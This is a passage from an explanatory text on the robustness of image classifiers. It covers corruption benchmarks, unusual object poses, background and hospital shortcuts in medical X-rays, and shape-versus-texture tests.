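The corruption error is 320/400 = 80%, so the new network makes fewer mistakes in fog than AlexNet, but it also makes fewer without fog. To measure how much accuracy each network loses, Hendrycks and Dietterich subtract the clean error at every severity before dividing, which gives (320 − 5 × 24) / (400 − 5 × 44) = 200/180, or 111%. Fog therefore reduces the new network's accuracy more than AlexNet's.

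Real networks of the period showed the same pattern. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, a widely used network from the middle of the decade, clean error fell from 43.5% to 23.9% and mCE from 100% to 76.7%, but relative mCE rose to 105.0%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness in itself had barely changed. The relative measure is somewhat unfair to accurate networks, though, because a network that starts with 24% error has more accuracy to lose than one that starts with 44%. Some designs also did better than ResNet-50 on both mCE and relative mCE. ResNeXt-50 had almost the same clean error (22.9%) but an mCE of 68.2% and a relative mCE of 88.6%, and the larger ResNeXt-101 reached 62.2% and 80.1%.

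These networks were trained only on ImageNet. Web-scale training sets probably include many images with blur, fog and JPEG compression, so researchers later built LAION-C, a set of less familiar distortions.

### Whether one corruption prepares a network for another

If networks misclassify corrupted images because they have never seen such corruptions, training on them should help. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on distorted images in 16 broad categories, where guessing would be correct about 6% of the time. Networks trained on a single distortion beat people on that distortion by a wide margin, but the benefit seldom carried over to other distortions.

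Uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel, and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns some pixels pure black or pure white, look similar to people. But a network trained on either kind scored close to chance on the other. Geirhos and colleagues then trained networks on all their training distortions except one of the two noises. Accuracy on the omitted noise was only 11% to 14%, compared with over 70% for a network trained on it directly.

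Here the change was new and the classes were familiar, unlike in the experiment with negatives of nine digits, where the network applied a familiar change to a new class. For example, a network might learn to cope with salt-and-pepper noise by ignoring pure black and white pixels, which would not help when every pixel is slightly wrong.

People have no such trouble with unfamiliar noise. Under strong uniform noise, one standard ImageNet network labelled almost every picture "bottle", whereas people spread their answers over all the categories. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) suggests that networks might treat noise as part of the object's surface, while people see it as a layer in front of the picture. If so, a network would process each new type of noise as a new material. This suggestion is based on the errors, not on a direct test.

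Training on one distortion can help with another if the two are similar enough. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained networks on various augmentations and tested them on motion blur, which none of the augmentations included. Colour changes didn't help, but geometric changes helped a lot. Their method overlays several altered copies of a picture, and when the copies are slightly shifted, the result looks like motion blur.

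They measured this similarity with the representation of a network that had trained without the augmentations in question. Write g(x) for its representation of image x. The effect of a change t is the average amount by which it moves the representation:

f(t) = average over images of [g(t(x)) − g(x)]

Mintun and colleagues measure the distance between an augmentation method and a corruption by sampling the augmentation many times and taking the distance from the corruption's average effect to the closest sample's effect. They use the closest sample because a few relevant training examples are enough to keep error low. When they mixed impulse noise and motion blur in training, error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained that noise.

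One study trained networks on 512 combinations of nine simple image augmentations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions tested, networks trained with augmentations closer to the corruption clearly tended to make fewer errors on it (rank correlation above 0.6). Brightness was one of the three exceptions.

If similarity is what matters, augmentation methods that do well on ImageNet-C should do worse on corruptions unlike the ones it contains. Mintun and colleagues chose ten such corruptions, at severities that made them about as hard as ImageNet-C for a network with standard training. The table gives error rates for some of the methods they tested.

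| Training | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar corruptions | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on dissimilar corruptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% | | |
| AutoAugment (learned mix of changes) | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 points | 2.0 points |
| AugMix (overlaid common changes) | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 points | 5.3 points |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 points | 1.1 points |

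AugMix and Patch Gaussian score equally well on ImageNet-C, but on the new corruptions Patch Gaussian loses nearly all of its advantage, while AugMix keeps more than half. The new corruptions were not simply harder, because networks whose robustness came mainly from something other than augmentation, such as a larger training set, showed no consistent decline. A good ImageNet-C score after augmentation therefore partly reflects how closely the augmentation resembles the test.

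### Objects in unusual poses

Photographs usually show a bus upright and from a convenient angle. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) used computer graphics to show 30 traffic-related objects, such as a school bus and a traffic light, in other positions while keeping everything else the same. A standard ImageNet network correctly classified 83.23% of the pictures that showed ordinary views. When the researchers chose the position and rotation at random, its median accuracy across objects was 3.09%.

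That figure overstates the effect of rotation, because many of the random positions were far from the camera, where the object is tiny. Correct answers were much more common when the object was close. In a second test, which is more informative about rotation, Alcorn and colleagues started from poses that the network recognised and changed one angle at a time to a random value. Turning the object about its vertical axis typically caused errors in 69% of cases, and changing either of the other two angles did so in more than 80%. Among 100 random changes to one angle, the smallest that caused an error was typically between 8 and 10 degrees.

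They also added pictures of the 30 objects in random poses to the training set of another network. Its error on random poses of those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%, but on seven other objects from the same classes it fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. Training on random poses of one bus hardly helped the network recognise another bus in such poses, whereas training on negatives of nine digits was enough for a network to recognise negatives of the tenth.

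Part of the reason may be that 30 objects are too few. Inversion is also a simpler change than rotation, because it applies the same calculation to every image and loses no information. Turning a bus over reveals its underside, which a picture of the front does not show, so the network would need to have learned something about how buses are built.

Turning the photograph itself is an easier case, because all the visible parts of the object stay visible. Geirhos and colleagues tested photographs turned by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and people did much better than all three of their ImageNet networks. Training on rotated pictures can largely fix this. Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, turned computer models of objects about three axes. Networks trained on rotated pictures did well when the object turned within the plane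 of the image, but still had trouble when it turned in depth. The networks did worst when the object was 90 degrees from its usual pose, whichever way it turned, rather than when it was upside down.

### ObjectNet

Computer graphics give precise control but may not look like photographs. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid thousands of people to photograph objects in their own homes. An app randomly chose one of four rooms, one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations, then showed an outline on the phone's screen to help the person line up the object. The test has 50,000 photographs of 313 kinds of household object, 113 of which are also ImageNet classes. It has no training set, and its terms of use forbid using its images to adjust any model's parameters.

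Barbu and colleagues tested six leading ImageNet networks from 2012 to 2018 on the shared classes. Accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet. The newer networks did better on both tests, but the gap remained large.

This drop is harder to interpret than one measured with computer graphics because ObjectNet changes the room, the camera angle and the rotation together, and also shows different objects. Clutter may also contribute. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) objects that Barbu and colleagues asked the networks to name one object in whole scenes that often contained several. Cropping each photograph to the intended object would be a fairer test of recognition. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) estimates that isolating the objects could raise accuracy by around 30% at best, which would still leave it at least 15% below accuracy on ImageNet. If so, clutter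 could account for more than half of the original drop.

Training on far more images did not remove the problem at first. *Objaverse* (2022) presents a large collection of 3D objects. The researchers rendered these objects from random angles to test versions of CLIP, a model that learns from web images and their captions, and concluded that the models were strongly overfit to standard views.

### People and networks on the same poses

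People can also struggle with odd angles, so judging the networks fairly requires human results on the same pictures. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, made 147 pictures of 51 objects, some upright and some rotated. The observer chose between two names for each picture, so guessing would score 50%.

| Observer | Upright | Rotated |
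| --- | --- | --- |
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |

The best of the five classifiers scored only 70.1% on rotated objects, despite training on 3.6 billion images. To check that the artificial look of the pictures was not the cause, Ollikka and colleagues turned the objects just 10 degrees from their usual pose, and the classifiers scored between 91.1% and 100%. These scores do not necessarily conflict with the errors that Alcorn and colleagues found after changes of 8 to 10 degrees, because that study used an older network that had to choose among 1,000 labels, often started from an unusual pose, and reported the smallest harmful change out of 100.

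The choice of pictures favoured people to some extent. Ollikka and colleagues used another neural network to select the poses, and that network had misclassified almost half of the rotated pictures. The five classifiers averaged 54.2% on those pictures and 80.0% on the rotated pictures that the selecting network had classified correctly. Even the higher average is well below people's near-perfect score.

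Viewing time matters because the classifiers process each image in a single pass and can't use extra time. People who saw rotated objects for only 40 milliseconds did about as badly as the classifiers, although they tended to make different mistakes. The human advantage on these pictures therefore seems to depend partly on processing that takes longer, such as signals passing back and forth between areas of the brain. Earlier comparisons that showed people each picture for a fraction of a second may have underestimated how well people can do.

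Ollikka and colleagues also tested seven models from 2023 and 2024 that handle both images and text on rotated objects. Claude 3 Opus scored 45.8%, which is below chance. This was possible because any answer other than the two names counted as wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 62.5% and GPT-4o 84.8%. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash reached 96.6% and 97.7%, about as high as people with unlimited time. The Gemini results show that at least some neural networks could handle such poses by 2024.

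These results do not show how Gemini recognized the rotated objects. Most of the models received the two names together with the picture, so they could check each name against what was visible, as people can. The five image classifiers first scored all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the researchers then compared the scores for the two names. Ollikka and colleagues point out another possible explanation, that Gemini had different training data. If those data included many objects at odd angles, the rotated pictures were less of a shift for Gemini than for the other models.

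## Changed backgrounds and other context cues

A classifier can fail when an object's context changes, even if the object itself looks the same. Context means everything in the picture except the object, such as the scenery, nearby objects and any marks that the camera or scanner leaves.

Context often predicts the label because of how people collect images. Farmers keep cows in pastures, so most photographs of cows contain grass. An automatic wildlife camera photographs the same patch of ground for months, and each patch has its own mix of animals. Suppose one camera takes 80 pictures of coyotes and 20 of bobcats, and a second takes 20 of coyotes and 80 of bobcats. A classifier that recognises only the two patches of ground would be right on 80% of new pictures from these cameras, but it could only guess at pictures from a third camera.

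A test has to break this link while leaving the object recognisable. Researchers have done this by photographing the same kinds of animal in new places, by pasting objects onto other backgrounds, and by deleting either the object or the background.

### Animals at new camera locations

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, used pictures from 20 camera traps (fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion) in the American Southwest. They trained the network on images taken at ten locations on even-numbered days. They tested it on images from the same locations on odd-numbered days, and on images from nine new locations in the same region, with the same 15 classes of animal. Because the cameras take pictures in short bursts, the researchers also scored whole bursts, counting a burst as correct if the network was right on any picture in it.

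| What the network saw | Error at training locations | Error at new locations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole picture | 19.06% | 41.04% |
| Picture cropped to the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% |
| Cropped, any picture in the burst correct | 5.52% | 12.06% |

Error more than doubled in every row. Cropping reduced the gap from 22.0 to 11.4 percentage points but did not close it, so the scenery outside the crop was not the only cause. A box around an animal still contains some ground and plants, and new locations also differ in lighting, camera model and distance to the animal. The test therefore measures the combined effect of changing location, including the change in background. The overall mix of species was similar in the two tests, so it probably does not explain the difference.

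Adding training images from the same locations improved accuracy only slightly, as one would expect if the extra images contain the same link between location and species. Accuracy on cropped images of animals at new locations was 80.6% with a quarter of the images from each training location, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them.

The paper also shows three photographs of cows with the labels that a commercial tagging service gave them. The service labelled a cow in an Alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "beach" but no animal, and for another it gave "mammal" but not "cow". Wen, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, cite the paper as reporting that networks wrongly attribute the label "cow" to the grass. Three photographs are too few to do more than illustrate that idea, and the camera-trap measurements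 are much better evidence.

*WildIng* (2026) tests a wildlife model on these pictures and on photographs from the African savanna. The shift between the two sets is much larger than the shift between neighbouring cameras.

### Swapping and deleting the background

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of backgrounds separately from other differences between places. They sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, so random guessing is right 11.1% of the time. They then cut the objects out of their photographs and recombined objects and backgrounds. The resulting test sets became a public benchmark, the Backgrounds Challenge.

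The table gives the accuracy of three ResNet-50 networks. The large training set has about four times as many images as the small one.

| Test images | Trained on ordinary photographs, large set | Trained on ordinary photographs, small set | Trained on random backgrounds, small set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary photograph | 96.3% | 86.0% | 73.2% |
| Object on another background from its own class | 89.9% | 73.8% | 71.3% |
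| Object on a background from a random class | 75.6% | 53.6% | 71.5% |
| Object on a background from one fixed wrong class | 71.2% | 48.8% | 71.1% |
| Object on black | 84.1% | 63.2% | 74.9% |
| Background only | 43.6% | 40.5% | 14.6% |

Comparing ordinary photographs with random-background versions would overstate the effect of the background, because pasting leaves rough edges and sometimes traces of the old scenery, which could cause errors by themselves. Images with same-class backgrounds have the same defects, and they differ systematically from the random versions only in whether the new background carries information about the right class. The accuracy gap between the two therefore isolates the effect of that information. For the network trained on the large set, accuracy fell by 20.7 points from ordinary photographs to random backgrounds. Switching to same-class backgrounds lowered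 it by 6.4 points, and the remaining 14.3 points are the background gap.

Across several network designs, the gap was 13 to 22 points for networks trained on the nine classes and 6 to 14 points for networks trained on all of ImageNet. Xiao and colleagues could not explain the difference. Training on finer classes reduced the gap by only 2.3 points. The evidence on whether more data reduces it is mixed. The gap in the table is 20.2 points for the small set and 14.3 for the large one, but it stayed almost the same in a separate experiment that varied only the number of images.

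The gap combines two effects, losing a helpful background and gaining a misleading one. The network trained on the large set classified objects more accurately on black backgrounds than on random ones, which suggests that a misleading background does more harm than a missing one. However, the black background may also have helped by making the object's outline unusually clear.

To make the background-only images, Xiao and colleagues covered the object's bounding box with strips of the surrounding scenery. The box can still be visible, and its size hints at the class. A network trained only on objects against black scored about 23% on these images, so some of the 43.6% score may come from the size of the box.

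Training on random backgrounds removed the gap, but accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 86.0% to 73.2%. Most of that loss came from training on pasted images, since a network trained on pasted objects with same-class backgrounds scored only 75.0% on ordinary photographs. Making the background uninformative lowered accuracy by only about two more points.

Xiao and colleagues also searched for the most misleading backgrounds. For 87.5% of the objects, they found at least one background that made the network answer with the background's class. This figure is a worst case over many backgrounds, so it is a poor guide to how often such errors happen in practice. In about 3% of ordinary photographs, the network seemed to recognise the object but gave a wrong answer because of the background.

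These tests treat every wrong background as equally wrong, although a forest is a less surprising place for a fox than a kitchen is. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, built a graded version. They took the readout weights that a classifier uses for each class and defined the distance between classes i and j as

D(i, j) = 1 − cos(uᵢ, uⱼ)

where uᵢ is the list of weights for class i. Two classes are close if the classifier looks for similar things in both. The researchers averaged this distance over ten classifiers. They then removed the objects from 1,137 photographs, filled the holes with software, and pasted in objects at increasing distances from the original one.

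All 35 models tested became less accurate as the distance grew, losing about 9 to 19 points between the closest and most distant objects. Both the closest and most distant objects were pasted in, so pasting itself does not explain the fall. The models included convolutional networks, newer transformer designs and CLIP, so background dependence was still common in 2026. Given only the background, six representative models chose the right class from 1,000 options an average of 13.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

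For a minority of backgrounds, mostly scenes of human activity, accuracy rose with distance instead of falling. The researchers found the same decline using distances from several independently trained vision models, but not using distances based on word meanings. The decline seems to depend on which classes look alike to a classifier, rather than on how related they are in general.

### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

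In natural photographs, nobody knows exactly how strongly the background predicts the label. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, set this strength when they made the Waterbirds dataset. They cut birds out of photographs in an existing collection and labelled seabirds and waterfowl "waterbird" and all others "landbird". They pasted each bird onto a picture of an ocean, a lake, a bamboo forest or a broadleaf forest.

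In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. In the test set, half of each kind of bird is on water and half on land.

Consider a rule that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" whenever it detects water. It is right on every image where bird and background agree and wrong on every image where they conflict. Its accuracy is therefore

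- on images mixed as in training: 0.95 × 100% + 0.05 × 0% = 95%
- on the balanced test: 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 0% = 50%

Averages can hide this failure. On images mixed as in training, the background rule beats a rule that looks only at the bird and is right 90% of the time. On the balanced test it has the same score as a coin toss. Worst-group accuracy avoids both problems because it counts only the worst combination of label and background. If each such combination is a group g, then

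worst-group accuracy = min over g of P(correct answer | group g)

| Rule | Average, mixed as in training | Average, balanced | Worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Background only | 95% | 50% | 0% |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Bird only, right 90% of the time | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, in the standard way. Its average accuracy, weighted to match the training mix, was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. The average barely reflects the problem because waterbirds on land make up only 56 of the 4,795 training images (1.2%), so mislabelling all of them would lower the average by only 1.2 points.

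A score of 60.0% also shows that the network did not follow the background rule, which would have scored 0%. It had come close to that rule after one pass through the training images, when average accuracy was 93.8% and worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. After 300 passes, it labelled every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, but still mislabelled many new ones. This matches the earlier worked example, in which the shortcut dominates the first training steps and a large network later memorises the exceptions.

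Worst-group accuracy covers only the groups that researchers define in advance. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed which species made up the minority group in Waterbirds, and most existing methods for raising worst-group accuracy then did notably worse. A good score on waterbirds in front of forests may therefore depend on the species of waterbird.

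### Chest X-rays and the hospitals they come from

Unlike scenery, the context in medical images can be almost invisible to people. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested them on X-rays from the same two sources and from a hospital network in Indiana. In the Mount Sinai data, 34.2% of images were labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana ones.

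The study measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen image with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image does surprisingly well. Let a be the share of pneumonia images that come from Mount Sinai and b the share of the other images that do. Counting ties as half,

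AUC = a(1 − b) + ½[ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)] = ½(1 + a − b)

In the full collection, 91.5% of the X-rays with pneumonia and 20.1% of those without it came from Mount Sinai, so ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gives an AUC of about 0.857. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 on the test images.

A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on the two hospitals' combined test images but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. Its AUC was 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone, so it did no worse in Indiana than at either hospital it had trained on. Its combined score was high largely because it ranked one hospital's patients above the other's, which doesn't help when all the patients come from one hospital.

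A separate network could identify the source of 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. The metal tokens that technicians place in the picture to mark left and right were strong clues, but most other regions of the image were also enough to identify the source. The pneumonia networks could therefore have used this information, but the result does not show that they did.

To test whether they did, the researchers drew training sets with 10,000 patients from each source. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% but varied each source's share of the cases.

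| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and the NIH | AUC, same two sources | AUC, Indiana |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% and 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% and 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the source did not predict the disease, the networks did as well on images from Indiana as on images from the two sources. When the source did predict it, performance rose on images from the two sources and fell in Indiana. Because the researchers set the pneumonia rates themselves, this is good evidence that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut. The individual Indiana figures are imprecise, since only 39 of the 3,807 images there showed pneumonia.

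Classifiers for COVID-19 had an even stronger shortcut, because many developers took their positive and negative images from different sources, so the source predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this practice with positive images from a repository of figures in scientific papers and other web sources, and negative images from the NIH. Their classifiers lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. Classifiers trained on the Spanish images also did much worse on the first dataset, even though the Spanish positive and negative images came from the same region.

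A drop at a new hospital could have other causes, and DeGrave and colleagues checked some of them. Simpler networks also did worse at the new hospital. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some positive patients might have had normal-looking lungs, but the drop remained when the researchers counted only cases where a radiologist saw signs of the disease. They also swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative image, which changed the predicted odds of COVID-19 more than swapping random patches of the same size did. Moving the collarbone region to the top edge of the image raised the odds, which suggests that the networks used differences in how patients were positioned.

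The researchers concluded that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of disease. This is an inference, because they measured the half of the performance that disappeared but not how much of the rest came from shortcuts that also work in Spain. For example, networks could recognise a patient's sex in both datasets, which could help if men and women had different infection rates.

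The source of the data affects which shortcuts a classifier can learn. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested four collections of COVID-19 X-rays for differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images. It found both differences in COVIDx, an early open collection that computer scientists assembled, and neither in the other three, which medical professionals curated.

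### Whether context is a fair cue

One can object that a classifier is right to use context. Xiao and colleagues note that people use it too, and may need the background when an object is blurry or distorted. On this view, it is sensible for a classifier to use water to help it recognise a duck, and a test that puts ducks in forests penalises it for having learned that ducks are often found on water.

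Waterbirds allows an exact version of this argument. Its makers chose the background using only the bird's class, so the evidence from the bird and the evidence from the background combine by multiplying their odds. Water favours "waterbird" by 0.95 to 0.05, or 19 to 1. Assume for simplicity that both kinds of bird are equally common:

- If the bird is clearly visible and its body favours "landbird" by 190 to 1, the combined odds are 190/19, or 10 to 1 for "landbird".
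- If the bird is blurry and its body favours "landbird" by only 2 to 1, the combined odds are 19/2, or 9.5 to 1 for "waterbird".

An ideal observer who knew only the training set would use the background and would mislabel some blurry landbirds on water. To show that a classifier relies too much on context, a test must check whether it follows the background even when the object is clearly visible. An error on an image where the two conflict is not enough, because the object may be too blurry to identify.

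In tests with changed backgrounds, classifiers often failed to identify objects that were still recognisable. On random backgrounds, Xiao and colleagues' network trained on ordinary photographs scored 53.6%, while a network of the same design trained on random backgrounds scored 71.5% on the same images, so the objects contained enough information to do much better. On Waterbirds, a method that minimises the loss on the worst-performing group (a combination of bird type and background) reached 91.4% accuracy on its worst group, so most of the birds were recognisable without a helpful background.

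Xiao and colleagues believe their networks rely on backgrounds more than people do, because most ImageNet photographs contain an object that people can easily recognise. They did not test people on the altered images, so it is less clear how people would compare.

Removing the background altogether would discard useful evidence. Wen and colleagues instead give the network the whole image, along with a rough first guess based on the foreground. Training encourages the network to start from the object, but it can still use the background.

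Using context is harder to justify for X-rays. The hospital where an X-ray was taken does help predict pneumonia in the combined data, but it doesn't help a doctor decide which patients within one hospital need treatment. A left-right marker has no medical connection to COVID-19, so swapping markers between images should not change the prediction.

Some cues are unsuitable even though they predict the diagnosis at every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so many X-rays of collapsed lungs also show a tube. Zech and colleagues warn that a classifier could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. It might pass a test at a new hospital, where doctors use the same treatment, and still miss collapsed lungs in emergency patients who do not yet have a tube.

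## Tests that separate shape from texture

People can recognise a cat by its outline, its ears and eyes, or its fur. These are all features of the cat, so changing the background cannot show which of them a classifier uses. Papers from 2018 and 2019 argued that convolutional networks (CNNs) recognise objects mainly by texture, the repeating pattern of a surface such as fur or skin. This challenged a common view in the 2010s that CNNs combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes.

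Researchers have used two kinds of test to find out whether a network relies on shape or texture. In one, they combine the shape of one object with the texture of another and see which one the network's label matches. In the other, they damage one cue at a time in ordinary photographs and measure how much accuracy the network loses. The results can differ because a network might follow texture when the cues conflict and still do well from shape alone when texture is missing.

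### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, first tested networks and people on black silhouettes and edge drawings. The networks were much worse than people at recognising the objects. However, these pictures look very different from the photographs used in training, so the unfamiliar style could have caused the errors. The researchers needed pictures that looked more like photographs but in which shape and texture indicated different objects.

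These images were made by style transfer, which adjusts the pixels of a new image until a trained network's responses to it meet two conditions. The responses at each position must resemble those to one picture, which preserves that picture's layout. The correlations between the responses of the network's filters, taken over the whole image, must resemble those for a second picture, which copies its texture but not its arrangement. Combining a photograph of a cat with a close-up of elephant skin in this way produces a cat with elephant skin. A standard ResNet-50 labelled the original cat photograph "tabby cat" with 71.1% confidence and the combined image "Indian elephant" with 63.9%.

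The full test has 1,280 mixtures from 16 categories, such as bear, bottle and truck. All four networks in the study had correctly classified every source picture, so they could recognise each cue on its own. People saw each mixture for a fraction of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Their instructions did not mention shape or texture and said that there was no right answer. The score is

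shape bias = shape decisions / (shape decisions + texture decisions)

If a network gives the shape's category for 20 of 100 mixtures, the texture's category for 60 and some other category for 20, its shape bias is 20/80, or 25%, because the last 20 answers are excluded.

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Another group of people still showed a substantial shape bias even though the researchers told them to ignore the shape and report the texture.

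### Training on stylised images

To find out whether the networks' design or their training data caused the bias, Geirhos and colleagues replaced the texture of every ImageNet picture with the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% after ordinary training. Both networks had the same design, so the researchers concluded that ImageNet had induced the texture bias.

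The network trained on stylised pictures also classified ordinary photographs fairly well. Its top-5 accuracy on them (how often the right label was among its five highest-scoring ones) was 82.6%, compared with 92.9% for a network trained on ordinary photographs. The network trained on ordinary photographs reached only 16.4% on stylised pictures.

Geirhos and colleagues also reported that stylised training made networks more robust to many distortions, and attributed this to greater shape bias. But on ImageNet-C, the network trained only on stylised pictures did no better than the ordinary one, despite its much higher shape bias. Mean corruption error was 76.7% after ordinary training, 77.3% after training on stylised pictures alone and 69.3% after training on both. The network trained only on stylised pictures also made more errors on clean photographs, which raises mean corruption error,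 so the comparison doesn't show whether shape bias helps.

### Recognising objects from small patches

Ordinary ImageNet training might favour texture because the task requires nothing more. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, tested how well a network can classify images without global shape, the overall arrangement of an object's parts. They modified a ResNet-50 to create a BagNet, which computes the evidence for each class in each small square patch separately, then averages it over the picture. Averaging discards the patches' positions, so five loose wheels would give a BagNet stronger evidence for "bicycle" than a normal photograph of a bicycle.

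Patches of 33 by 33 pixels, taken from pictures 224 pixels wide, were enough for a top-5 accuracy of 87.6%. Patches of 17 by 17 pixels gave 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet. Some of the useful patches did not show the object. The network often identified the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because people hold the fish up to be photographed.

Stylised pictures remove much of this local evidence. Geirhos and colleagues found that a BagNet with 9-pixel patches reached 70.0% top-5 accuracy when trained and tested on ordinary ImageNet, but only 10.0% when trained and tested on the stylised version. An unrestricted ResNet-50 reached 79.0% on the stylised version.

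BagNets show that a network can do well on ImageNet using local features, but not that other networks rely on them. Brendel and Bethge found more direct evidence that VGG-16 does. They scrambled photographs with an algorithm that keeps the statistics of a network's internal responses but destroys the layout, and VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. Deeper networks combined information from distant parts of the picture more than VGG-16 did, and the scrambling algorithm does not work for ResNets.

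Local evidence also includes more than texture. BagNets often relied on 33-pixel patches that contained an eye or a beak, which are small shapes rather than repeating patterns. Much of the later disagreement is about whether to count evidence of this size as texture or as shape.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, identified three flaws in the cue-conflict test:

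- The transferred "texture" also carries colour and pieces of shape, so a texture decision may not rest on texture.
- Style transfer covers the background as well as the object, which gives the texture more area than the shape.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape.

Control experiments in the original paper are relevant to the last two objections. When Geirhos and colleagues filled silhouettes with texture and left the background white, the networks' texture bias was weaker, as the second objection would predict. This result also fits Hermann and colleagues' finding that networks rely too heavily on whatever covers more pixels. The icons are less likely to explain the human result, because people favoured shape even when told to report texture, although they were still using the same icons.

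Burgert and colleagues instead altered ordinary photographs from 16 categories. They cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the tiles, using a 3-by-3 grid to disrupt global shape and a 6-by-6 grid to disrupt local shape. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people took the same test, choosing from written category names instead of icons. The table gives accuracy on the altered pictures as a share of accuracy on the originals.

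| Observer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

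A network that relied mainly on fine texture should do well on the 6-by-6 shuffle, which leaves the surface pattern inside each tile untouched. The ResNet-50 with basic training kept only 28% of its accuracy on this test, but 80% when the filter reduced texture. Burgert and colleagues concluded that such networks depend mostly on local shape. ResNet-50 did much better on the shuffle after modern training, which uses stronger augmentation and lasts longer. But modern training did not always help, as EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 kept only 24% and 22%.

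The results agree with the BagNet experiments better than the papers' titles suggest. About 44% of the 33-pixel patches in a picture lie inside a single tile of the 3-by-3 grid and survive the shuffle intact, compared with only about 3% for the 6-by-6 grid. A network that used only patches of this size would therefore also classify coarsely shuffled pictures much more accurately than finely shuffled ones. Both sets of results are consistent with networks that use features a few dozen pixels wide, whether we call them textures or parts.

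The percentages depend on the scoring. Burgert and colleagues counted a network's answer only if its confidence was above 50%. When they instead counted the most probable category regardless of confidence, the basic ResNet-50's score for local shape rose from 28% to 36%, and ConvNeXtV2's rose from 65% to 75%, close to the human figure. They also point out that some modern augmentations, such as blanking out square regions, resemble the shuffle, so shuffled pictures may be less of a shift for networks trained with them.

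The features that networks depend on also vary with the subject of the images. Using the same method, Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on medical images generally depended more on colour, while networks trained on aerial and satellite images generally depended more on texture.

### Whether the alterations do equal damage

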